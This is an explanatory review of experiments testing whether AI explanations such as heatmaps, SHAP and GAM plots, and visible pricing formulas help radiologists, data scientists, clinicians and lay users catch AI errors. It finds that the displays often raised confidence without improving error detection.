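# When AI explanations raise experts' trust but not their accuracy

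## How trust, reliance and error detection are measured

A visual explanation is a picture or plot that indicates what an AI system's output was based on. Radiologists get coloured patches on scans, and data scientists get charts of how much each variable raised or lowered a prediction. Developers add these displays largely so that the person in charge can notice when the AI is wrong. In several experiments, the displays raised trust or confidence but did not help people catch errors. In some they made errors harder to catch, and in a few they made errors easier to catch.

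Suppose a hospital doctor is looking at a patient's chest X-ray and has to decide what to treat. The AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia when the patient has heart failure. The software puts a red and yellow patch over the lower part of one lung to mark the area that counted most towards its diagnosis.

If the patch were on the patient's shoulder, the doctor would have good reason to reject the diagnosis. The hope is that explanations will help people spot wrong answers by revealing the bad reasons behind them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for diagnosis, describes the same hope and adds that it often fails in practice. In this case the patch is on lung tissue, roughly where a doctor would look for pneumonia anyway, so the doctor has no reason to doubt the diagnosis based on its location.

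A study could repeat this scene with many doctors and many X-rays, half of them with the coloured patch. It might find that the patch makes no difference to how many wrong diagnoses the doctors reject, or that it leads them to accept errors they would otherwise have caught. Or it might find that the patch raises their trust in the AI, which leaves open how many errors they catch. Evidence for one of these findings is weak evidence for the others. Higher trust on a questionnaire does not show that doctors missed any errors, and a small study that finds no change in how many they catch does not show that the patch is harmless.

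### Heatmaps, faithful and plausible

The coloured patch is a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Software computes it from the model using one of several methods, which sometimes give different results. Heatmaps for text colour words instead of pixels.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim, which can be false, about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it looks right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that plausibility doesn't depend on the answer being correct either. Researchers often score plausibility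 by how closely the highlighted parts match those human annotators picked.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

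An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary program that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon find the punctuation odd, distrust those answers, and do better at the task, even though the colouring would have nothing to do with how the model works. Studies therefore need to test separately whether an explanation helps users catch errors and whether it is faithful.

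### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's stated belief that the AI is right or dependable, and researchers measure it by questionnaire or rating. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's advice, measured by whether their final decision follows it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for keeping the two separate and show how easily they are confused. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan reported that heatmaps and examples increased trust, but they measured how often people followed the machine. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found that showing people the workings of a university admissions algorithm had no effect on trust. These results don't conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance rather than trust.

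How much people say they trust an AI can differ from how much they rely on it. A doctor may rate the AI six out of seven for trust and still overrule it on the next X-ray. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether someone follows advice. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers test trust, found several studies in which questionnaire answers and behaviour did not match, and noted that self-reported trust remains the most common measure.

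If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia, the final diagnosis doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment.

Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Error detection means reaching the right decision when the AI's advice is wrong, which is a slightly stricter test than avoiding over-reliance. A doctor who rejects the AI's incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia but then wrongly diagnoses asthma has avoided over-reliance but doesn't meet the definition of error detection. When there are only two possible answers, the two tests are equivalent.

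Experiments differ in how they count over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of them. Ten counted any final agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another ten excluded such cases and measured whether people who started with the right answer kept it. The same person can therefore count as over-relying in one paper and be left out of the count in another. Sixteen of the 22 also reported the accuracy of final decisions, which is the measure most likely to mislead.

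### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

Let p be the AI's accuracy, that is, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let a be the human's accuracy in those cases, and b the human's accuracy in the cases where the advice is wrong. Then

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Error detection is b alone. The average mixes it with a, and if the AI is usually right, a gets nearly all the weight.

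Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. Adding a heatmap raises doctors' accuracy when the AI is right (a) from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers their accuracy when it is wrong (b) from 0.60 to 0.40. Their overall accuracy rises from 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.870 to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. Over a thousand patients, they get 45 more cases right where the AI was right and 20 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 25. Researchers could truthfully report that the heatmap improved accuracy, even though the doctors now catch 40 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 60.

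With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, the same doctors' accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.73. The break-even point is p = 0.8. The doctors' habits and the heatmap are the same in these cases, and only the AI's error rate differs. Better average accuracy can therefore hide worse error detection, and a display that passed its trial with a good model may do net harm when used for patients on whom the model performs badly.

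*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports something close to this pattern in real data. People worked on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were, and explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the formula, this raises *a* and lowers *b*.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the values the formula needs. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, using listings chosen so that the AI's advice was right for exactly 75% of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict were correct on 67.8% of the listings where the AI was right (a) and 43.8% of those where it was wrong (b), for an overall accuracy of 61.8%. Another group also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data,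 with a written explanation for each verdict. This group had a higher overall accuracy, 66.9%, and did better when the AI was right (a = 77.4%) but worse when it was wrong (b = 35.4%).

The evidence that people rejected wrong advice less often is weak. Across all four groups, the differences in how people handled wrong advice were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest drop came from showing the separate verdicts, which cut the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Written explanations alone made people follow correct advice more often but did not detectably change how often they rejected wrong advice. The participants were lay people, and all four groups scored, on average, below the 75% they would have got by always copying the AI.

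The overall rate at which people follow an AI doesn't show whether they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. They score 100% if they follow it whenever it is right and correct it whenever it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override only advice that was right. The reliance rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring reliance separately for right and wrong advice.

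### Wrong advice without an explanation

To judge a heatmap's effect, one first needs to know how wrong advice affects experts without it. The danger is usually called automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Some researchers use a narrower definition that is easier to score. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, defines it as changing to a less correct answer because of the computer.

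In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

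Those figures are a and b, measured directly. The study did not measure how the same radiologists would have scored on those images without a suggestion, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the advice caused. The AI was also fake, and it erred in 30% of the test cases, far more than Sánchez thinks realistic for systems in clinical use. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same bad advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels, so part of what is called automation bias may be how doctors respond to advice from any source.

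*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The tool outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score up to 100, but did not explain why a region looked suspicious. The researchers deliberately included many cases the tool had got wrong: 14 cancers it had missed (false negatives) and 14 healthy cases in which it had flagged something (false positives).

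On the fourteen cancers the AI missed, the expert readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. The readers also moved their eyes less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

By contrast, readers did better with the AI on healthy cases it had wrongly flagged, and their median specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI drew three outlines, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Wrong advice therefore did not always mislead these readers. The damage came from missing marks, which give readers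 no stated reason to find fault with.

The study is small, and in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) lists its limits as including the use of a single vendor and the readers' little experience of working with AI. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so some of the change could in principle come from doing a second round. But fatigue or boredom would probably have changed how they looked at all the cases, and their eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong.

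AI support can still improve screening on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but when it misses a cancer, radiologists may spend less time on the area that contains it. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per thousand women, and cancers found between screening rounds did not become more common. These results are averages over a whole population, in which the AI's misses are rare.

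## Model displays that hid mistakes from data scientists and lay users

The mammogram readers saw a category or an outline but no reason for it. Reasons are easier to give when an AI works from a table instead of an image. Each row describes a person, a loan or a flat, and each column holds one input to the model (also called a feature), such as age or floor area. Because every input has a name, software can chart how much each one counted towards a prediction, and for the simplest models it can print the whole formula.

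Two teams with members at Microsoft tested whether such displays help people notice mistakes. One team watched data scientists, who build and check these models for a living, and the other ran controlled experiments on members of the public. In both cases the display contained a clue to the mistake, but many people did not act on it.

### How to read the plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave data scientists a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant also got one of two free, widely used tools that plot what such a model does.

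One tool builds a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives a person points for each input separately and then adds them up:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(weekly hours) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of a large income. Each curve depends on a single input, so the software can plot it. The plot for age, for example, has age along the bottom and the points for each age up the side. If the curve has a spike at 50, 50-year-olds get extra points that people aged 49 or 51 do not. Because the model is made of these curves, the plots show exactly how it computes the score.

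The other tool, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), works on models that do not split into separate curves. It takes one prediction and divides the credit for it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. Call the set of all inputs F, and let f(S) be the model's expected output when it has only the inputs in the subset S. The SHAP value of input i is then

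φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when input i joins the inputs in S. The fraction weights the subsets so that φᵢ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

Suppose a model gives a 24% chance of a high income when it has no facts about a person, 34% when it has only their age, 44% when it has only their education, and 64% when it has both. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added after education, so its SHAP value is the average, 15. Education adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 40 points, the difference between 24% and 64%. SHAP values always add up to the prediction in this way (*Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026).

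A model that takes eight inputs cannot run on one, so the software has to fill in the other seven, for example with a fixed reference value or with values from other rows of the table. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the method that differ only in how they fill in missing inputs, and the versions can rank the same inputs differently.

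Both tools offer three views. A chart for one person shows which inputs raised that person's prediction and which lowered it. A chart for one input, such as age or education level, shows its effect across all its values. SHAP draws this second chart as a cloud of dots, one per person, instead of a curve. A bar chart ranks the inputs by overall importance. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) explains that many tools calculate these bars by dropping the plus and minus signs from the individual scores and taking the average. An input that adds ten points for half the people and removes ten for the other half therefore gets the same bar as one that adds ten for everybody.

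SHAP values can mislead when the inputs interact strongly, because a single number per input doesn't show how that input's effect depends on the others. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests checking for this by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the complex model, SHAP's explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Kaur and colleagues' GAM was 90.7% accurate and the model behind their SHAP plots was 90.4% accurate, so misleading plots probably don't explain what the data scientists missed.

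### Faults in the census data

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work. They then built those problems into an exercise for eleven others, six using the GAM tool and five using SHAP. The participants worked in a notebook, the interactive document in which data scientists usually write and run code. They had a printed tutorial on their tool and could explore the data freely before answering ten questions, six of which led them towards the problems.

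| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Overwrote the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Spread one group of workers over three labels: "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
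| Changes over time | Asked whether a model of 1994 incomes would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked for ways to improve the model from the plots of 20 misclassified people | 8 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems, but this overstates how much the plots helped. Most people caught only the last two, which can be noticed without spotting anything odd in a chart. For example, a person can doubt that a model of 1994 incomes still works without looking at a plot. The other four problems were faults in the data itself. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice one of these faults, and did so 11 times, or one in four. The scoring was also lenient, since participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying they would want more tests, and the questions pointed them to the affected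 inputs.

The researchers had changed some ages to 38, but only for high earners, so the models learned to predict a high income for anyone of that age. The plots showed this as a spike. One GAM user saw it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

One SHAP user checked the plot, as a careful analyst should, by running a separate statistical test on age. The test agreed with the plot, and the participant concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same altered data, so it could confirm only that the plot matched the data. The plot accurately showed what the model had learned from bad data. Catching the problem required outside knowledge, such as the fact that incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39.

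Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Some gave reasons for their confidence that were unrelated to the model. One assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another trusted the tool more because no other software had shown them a model's workings. Trust in the tool, measured with a standard questionnaire, rose from 3.7 before the exercise to 3.9 after, a change much too small to be meaningful with eleven participants. The study therefore found that participants were highly confident while missing faults, but it didn't find that the plots raised their trust.

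Two participants instead largely gave up on their tools. One of them had noticed that the charts used different scales, so bars of the same length meant different things. Many of the others did not notice and misjudged how much each input had contributed.

### Plots with the labels rearranged

Eleven people at one company are a small group, so the researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. The respondents saw the same data and models, but as ready-made results instead of a live notebook. Half saw the real plots. The rest saw overall rankings and individual charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

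People rated the rearranged explanations as just as reasonable as the real ones, which suggests they weren't checking the explanations against what they knew about income. This result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful.

People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, and the drop was larger among GAM users than among SHAP users. But they were no more likely to write down a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two thirds of respondents gave it a favourable deployment rating, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% were against.

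The written answers suggest how people convinced themselves that the plots made sense. One respondent with rearranged SHAP plots noted that the person was married, white, college-educated and in full-time private work, and concluded that a high income "makes actual sense". Another, who had the real plots, explained a higher prediction for widowed people by saying that they were more likely to inherit. People can easily think of an explanation for nearly any combination of inputs and income, including those the researchers produced by shuffling labels.

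Many respondents also didn't understand what the plots showed. One axis of every plot showed the score, the amount an input adds or removes. When the survey asked what the axes stood for, only 5.6% described the score accurately for the charts of a single person, and 1.9% for each of the other two views. About half misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the people's actual incomes. GAM users did better than SHAP users on questions about reading values off the plots, with less mental effort. The two tools draw their charts differently, so this may reflect the design of the charts as much as the method.

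Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer were less confident in the model and less willing to deploy it. Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they are weak (−0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model) and come from unplanned analyses. One respondent with four years' experience, who was shown rearranged plots, saw no red flags, while another with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

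A major limitation of this study is that every participant had plots. Four of eleven people noticed the false ages, but perhaps only two would have noticed them in the raw table, or perhaps eight. Kaur and colleagues show that professionals can look at a fault in a chart and approve of it. Testing whether the chart made them worse at finding faults would require an experiment with a comparison group.

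### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 online workers in total. Participants estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each flat, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, along with a model's price estimate.

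In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part in one of five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two of the eight facts or all of them, and which was either visible or hidden. People with a visible model saw how much money it added or subtracted for each fact. People with a hidden model saw only which facts went in and what price came out. The fifth group had no model. The visible two-input model came down to one line:

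price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built the two-input and eight-input models to give the same rounded estimates for nearly all the flats. Any difference between the groups on those flats must therefore come from the display. Participants practised on ten flats, learning the real price after each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of these twelve, they predicted the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own.

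The last two flats tested whether participants would notice a bad valuation. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The two-input model valued a one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat of 750 square feet at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million.

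The visible formula showed that the model added a very large amount for each bathroom and, in the two-input version, ignored bedrooms. Yet people who saw it stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million prediction for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat than people who did not (p = 0.003). Those who saw the two-input formula stayed closest. The later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that their average estimate was $1.48 million, $20,000 below the prediction.

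The team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The result held up, with stronger statistical evidence (p < 0.001). The visible two-input group averaged $146,000, against a model estimate of $150,000.

These effects are reliable but small. The paper's statistical tables imply that seeing the formula kept people about $37,000 closer to the model in the first experiment and about $7,000 closer in the second. Those differences are roughly a fifth and a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. The flat was invented and has no true price, so the researchers had to judge that the model's estimate was a mistake. That judgment is safe, but nobody can calculate how large the right correction would have been.

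Results for the real flat with two bathrooms were less clear. The team had chosen in advance to measure how far participants ended up from the model's estimate, and on that measure there was no detectable difference in either experiment between those who saw the model's formula and those who didn't. In an additional analysis, people who saw the formula ended up further from the true price. The researchers suggest that two bathrooms may not be odd enough to make the flat stand out.

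People with any model estimated this flat's price less accurately than people without one, even though the model made them more accurate on ordinary flats. The same happened to the mammogram readers when the AI was wrong. In the flat-pricing task, showing people the model's formula made the problem worse.

In the first experiment, people with the visible two-input model were more confident in the model's estimates than people with the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it any more closely on ordinary flats. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence disappeared, but people still failed to correct the model's estimate for the three-bathroom flat. Measuring confidence alone in that experiment would have missed the display's effect.

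### Information overload

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve flats on their own before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. Showing the formula no longer did any harm. On the three-bathroom flat, the groups with the formula visible and hidden were practically identical (p = 0.85).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the change. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's answer still on the screen. People who could see the simple formula guessed that answer accurately, so for the odd flats they saw a number that was far too high. In the third experiment, people saw their own earlier estimate instead.

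The other explanation is information overload. A screen full of coefficients and sums takes up attention, so people are less likely to notice that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms. Participants in the third experiment studied each flat before any coefficients appeared.

To separate the two, the team ran a fourth experiment with 800 people. It removed the step in which people guess the model's answer, since that guess had given them a misleading anchor. Everyone used a two-input model, either visible or hidden. The two odd flats were the one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet and another with three bathrooms in 350. For these flats, half the participants saw a warning in red about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

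Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who did not, as before, on both flats (p < 0.001). Anchoring on their own guess therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The message made people correct more, and on the 726-square-foot flat it removed the difference between visible and hidden models (p = 0.996). On the 350-square-foot flat, the gap was about half as large as without the message, and what remained could be chance (p = 0.10).

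This supports the overload account but doesn't prove it. The message told people what to look at, so it would help anyone who had missed the bathrooms, whatever the cause. The experiments did not track where people looked, and the team acknowledges in the later version of the paper that it did not observe people's reasoning directly.

In the first two experiments, people with the visible two-input model stayed closest to the model's answer on the three-bathroom flat, though their display had only three numbers. If numbers on the screen distract people, those with the visible eight-input model should have done worst on that flat, because they saw the most numbers. They did do worst on ordinary flats, both at guessing the model's answers and at pricing. That is a sign of overload, though not of overload hiding an error. Some people may have followed the short formula because they understood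 it and found it sensible, which is one of several psychological explanations for why a plausible explanation persuades.

People with the two-input model also knew six things about each flat that the model didn't use. The published version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) relates this to what psychologists call the broken-leg problem. A model may be excellent at predicting how often someone goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. Doctors and loan officers often have such extra information. The experiments suggest that displaying the information a model uses can draw people's attention away from what it leaves out.

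Visible formulas can still help people find errors. The researchers designed flats that the model would misprice by reading its coefficients, which showed that it would greatly overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time, were looking for a weakness, and could invent a flat to exploit it, while the participants had a single flat to look at and a price to enter.

### Experts, controls and newer experiments

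Random assignment lets Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude, as Kaur and colleagues cannot, that the display itself made people correct errors less. But their participants were online workers paid a flat $1 to $2.50, with no training in property or statistics and little to lose from a bad estimate. The models were linear formulas, and the main result comes from two invented flats. A professional valuer would probably notice three bathrooms in 350 square feet with or without a red warning. The same team ran the replication, using the same flats.

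*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), a newer experiment, tested whether extra detail can make a bad model look good. Different groups of participants, again recruited from an online platform, saw explanations of a biased model with one of three levels of "trust junk", information that seems detailed but is distracting or incomplete. As its title reports, this led to unjustified support for the model. The effect goes beyond overload, because the extra material gives people a reason to approve of the model as well as distracting them from its faults.

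Oliveira e Silva and colleagues come closer to combining experts with experimental control. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, together reviewed 3,735 cases in an interface that resembled the analysts' usual software. The cases came from five datasets, which included real financial transactions. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and either no explanation or a SHAP-type bar chart with short reasons in words, in one of the eight versions. They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses in both conditions.

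None of the eight versions made participants' decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made participants more confident in their decisions. The explanations' technical scores, including those for faithfulness, did not predict which ones people would find clear or useful. A company that picked the version with the best technical score therefore could not be sure that its analysts would make better decisions.

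The finding concerns overall accuracy, so the charts may still have affected error detection. The confidence ratings measured how sure analysts felt of their own decisions, not how much they trusted the model. Unlike Kaur and colleagues' data scientists, the analysts judged one case at a time, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model or its data.

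## Hospital clinicians shown heatmaps from a biased model

To test whether a visual explanation helps experts catch errors, researchers have to give experts wrong advice and randomly choose who also sees the explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this with 457 clinicians across 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients), nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34. They treat the kind of patient in the study but, unlike radiologists, do not read X-rays for a living.

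All the patients had acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious difficulty in breathing. It has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have one, several or none of them. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with drugs that drain fluid, and COPD with steroids.

According to a copy of the study's registry entry on Syfrah, the researchers expected a biased model to make clinicians less accurate and heatmaps to undo part of that harm. US regulators had similar hopes when they asked developers to make a model's logic visible to clinicians.

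### Nine patients and two groups

Each clinician worked through nine case descriptions (vignettes) in an online survey. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely each of the three diseases was, making 27 judgements in all. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the first two cases came without AI input, the next six came with it, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

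For each disease, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the scores alone (231 clinicians) or the scores with heatmaps (226). According to the registry entry, a heatmap appeared over the X-ray only when a score was above 50, so clinicians saw no explanation for scores of 50 or below.

Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, which the team had trained to be reasonably accurate, and the other three used a biased one. The clinicians did not know which was which. The researchers had prepared three biases, and each clinician met one of them:

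| Disease | Patients to whom the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Anyone aged 80 or over |
| Heart failure | Anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | Anyone whose X-ray the researchers had put through an image filter |

The scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model, so at most three of the 18 AI scores a clinician saw were biased. A biased score could also be right by chance, since some people over 80 do have pneumonia. Clinicians' accuracy with the biased model is therefore a close but imperfect measure of how well they detected its errors.

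### Why the heatmap lit up bone

The researchers trained the biased pneumonia model to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The team had already shown that neural networks can predict a patient's age from a chest X-ray. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues trained networks to predict personal traits from these images. They scored each network by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On patients from one large hospital, the networks reached 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more. For age, they reached only 0.72 at that hospital, but 0.90 and 0.95 on two large public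 collections of X-rays. The networks could also distinguish which of two noise-reducing filters the researchers had applied to an image, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the easiest pair.

A diagnostic model can learn such traits by accident. If most of the heart failure patients in its training data are old, the model may learn to predict heart failure from signs of age instead of signs of the disease. Researchers call this a shortcut. The 2020 team trained a model on data in which sex and heart failure matched perfectly, then tested it on patients for whom the two were unrelated. Its AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on data without the link. The 2023 age model is an extreme case because it relies only on the shortcut.

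The heatmaps came from a common method called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). A neural network of this type turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. The network in the 2020 study ended with 1,024 grids. Grad-CAM adds them up, place by place:

heat at a place = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄

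Here A₁ is the first grid's value at that place, and w₁ measures how much the model's output rises when the first pattern gets stronger. The software stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it in.

The heatmap is calculated from the network's output, whatever that output is called on the screen. An age model uses the parts of an X-ray that change with age. In the 2020 study, its heatmaps highlighted bones and joints, and the team inferred that the network was using bone density. Labeling the age score "pneumonia" does not shift the highlighting to the lungs.

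In an example heatmap that the university published, yellow and green cover the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmap is much like the imagined one with a patch on the shoulder. It was at least roughly faithful, because it marked what the model had used, but it was not plausible as evidence of lung disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these heatmaps to be obvious and was surprised that they made no apparent difference.

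The researchers could read such heatmaps more easily because they knew what they had trained each model to predict. In 2020 they used one to work out how a model they had trained to guess a patient's type of health insurance reached its answers. The heatmap highlighted bone edges and joints, which suggested that the model was estimating age. The clinicians, by contrast, had to infer from colour on a collarbone that a score labelled "pneumonia" had little to do with pneumonia.

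### What the heatmaps changed

Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of their judgements right. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

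With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range is equivalent to anything from 27 more mistakes to 72 fewer per thousand judgements. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that heatmaps either reduced or increased the harm done by the biased model. It also cannot rule out a useful benefit, because an improvement of 7.2 points would recover nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

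The heatmaps did not fully undo the harm from the biased model. Clinicians who saw them still did worse than clinicians without AI, by 4.9 points even at the most favourable end of the interval, so a hospital could not count on these heatmaps to make the model safe.

The paper's summary goes a little further and concludes that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But the outcomes in the registry entry cover only correct diagnoses and treatments, and a clinician might have recognised that something was wrong with the model and still picked the wrong disease. The outcomes don't measure trust either, so the study leaves open whether the heatmaps made clinicians trust the AI more.

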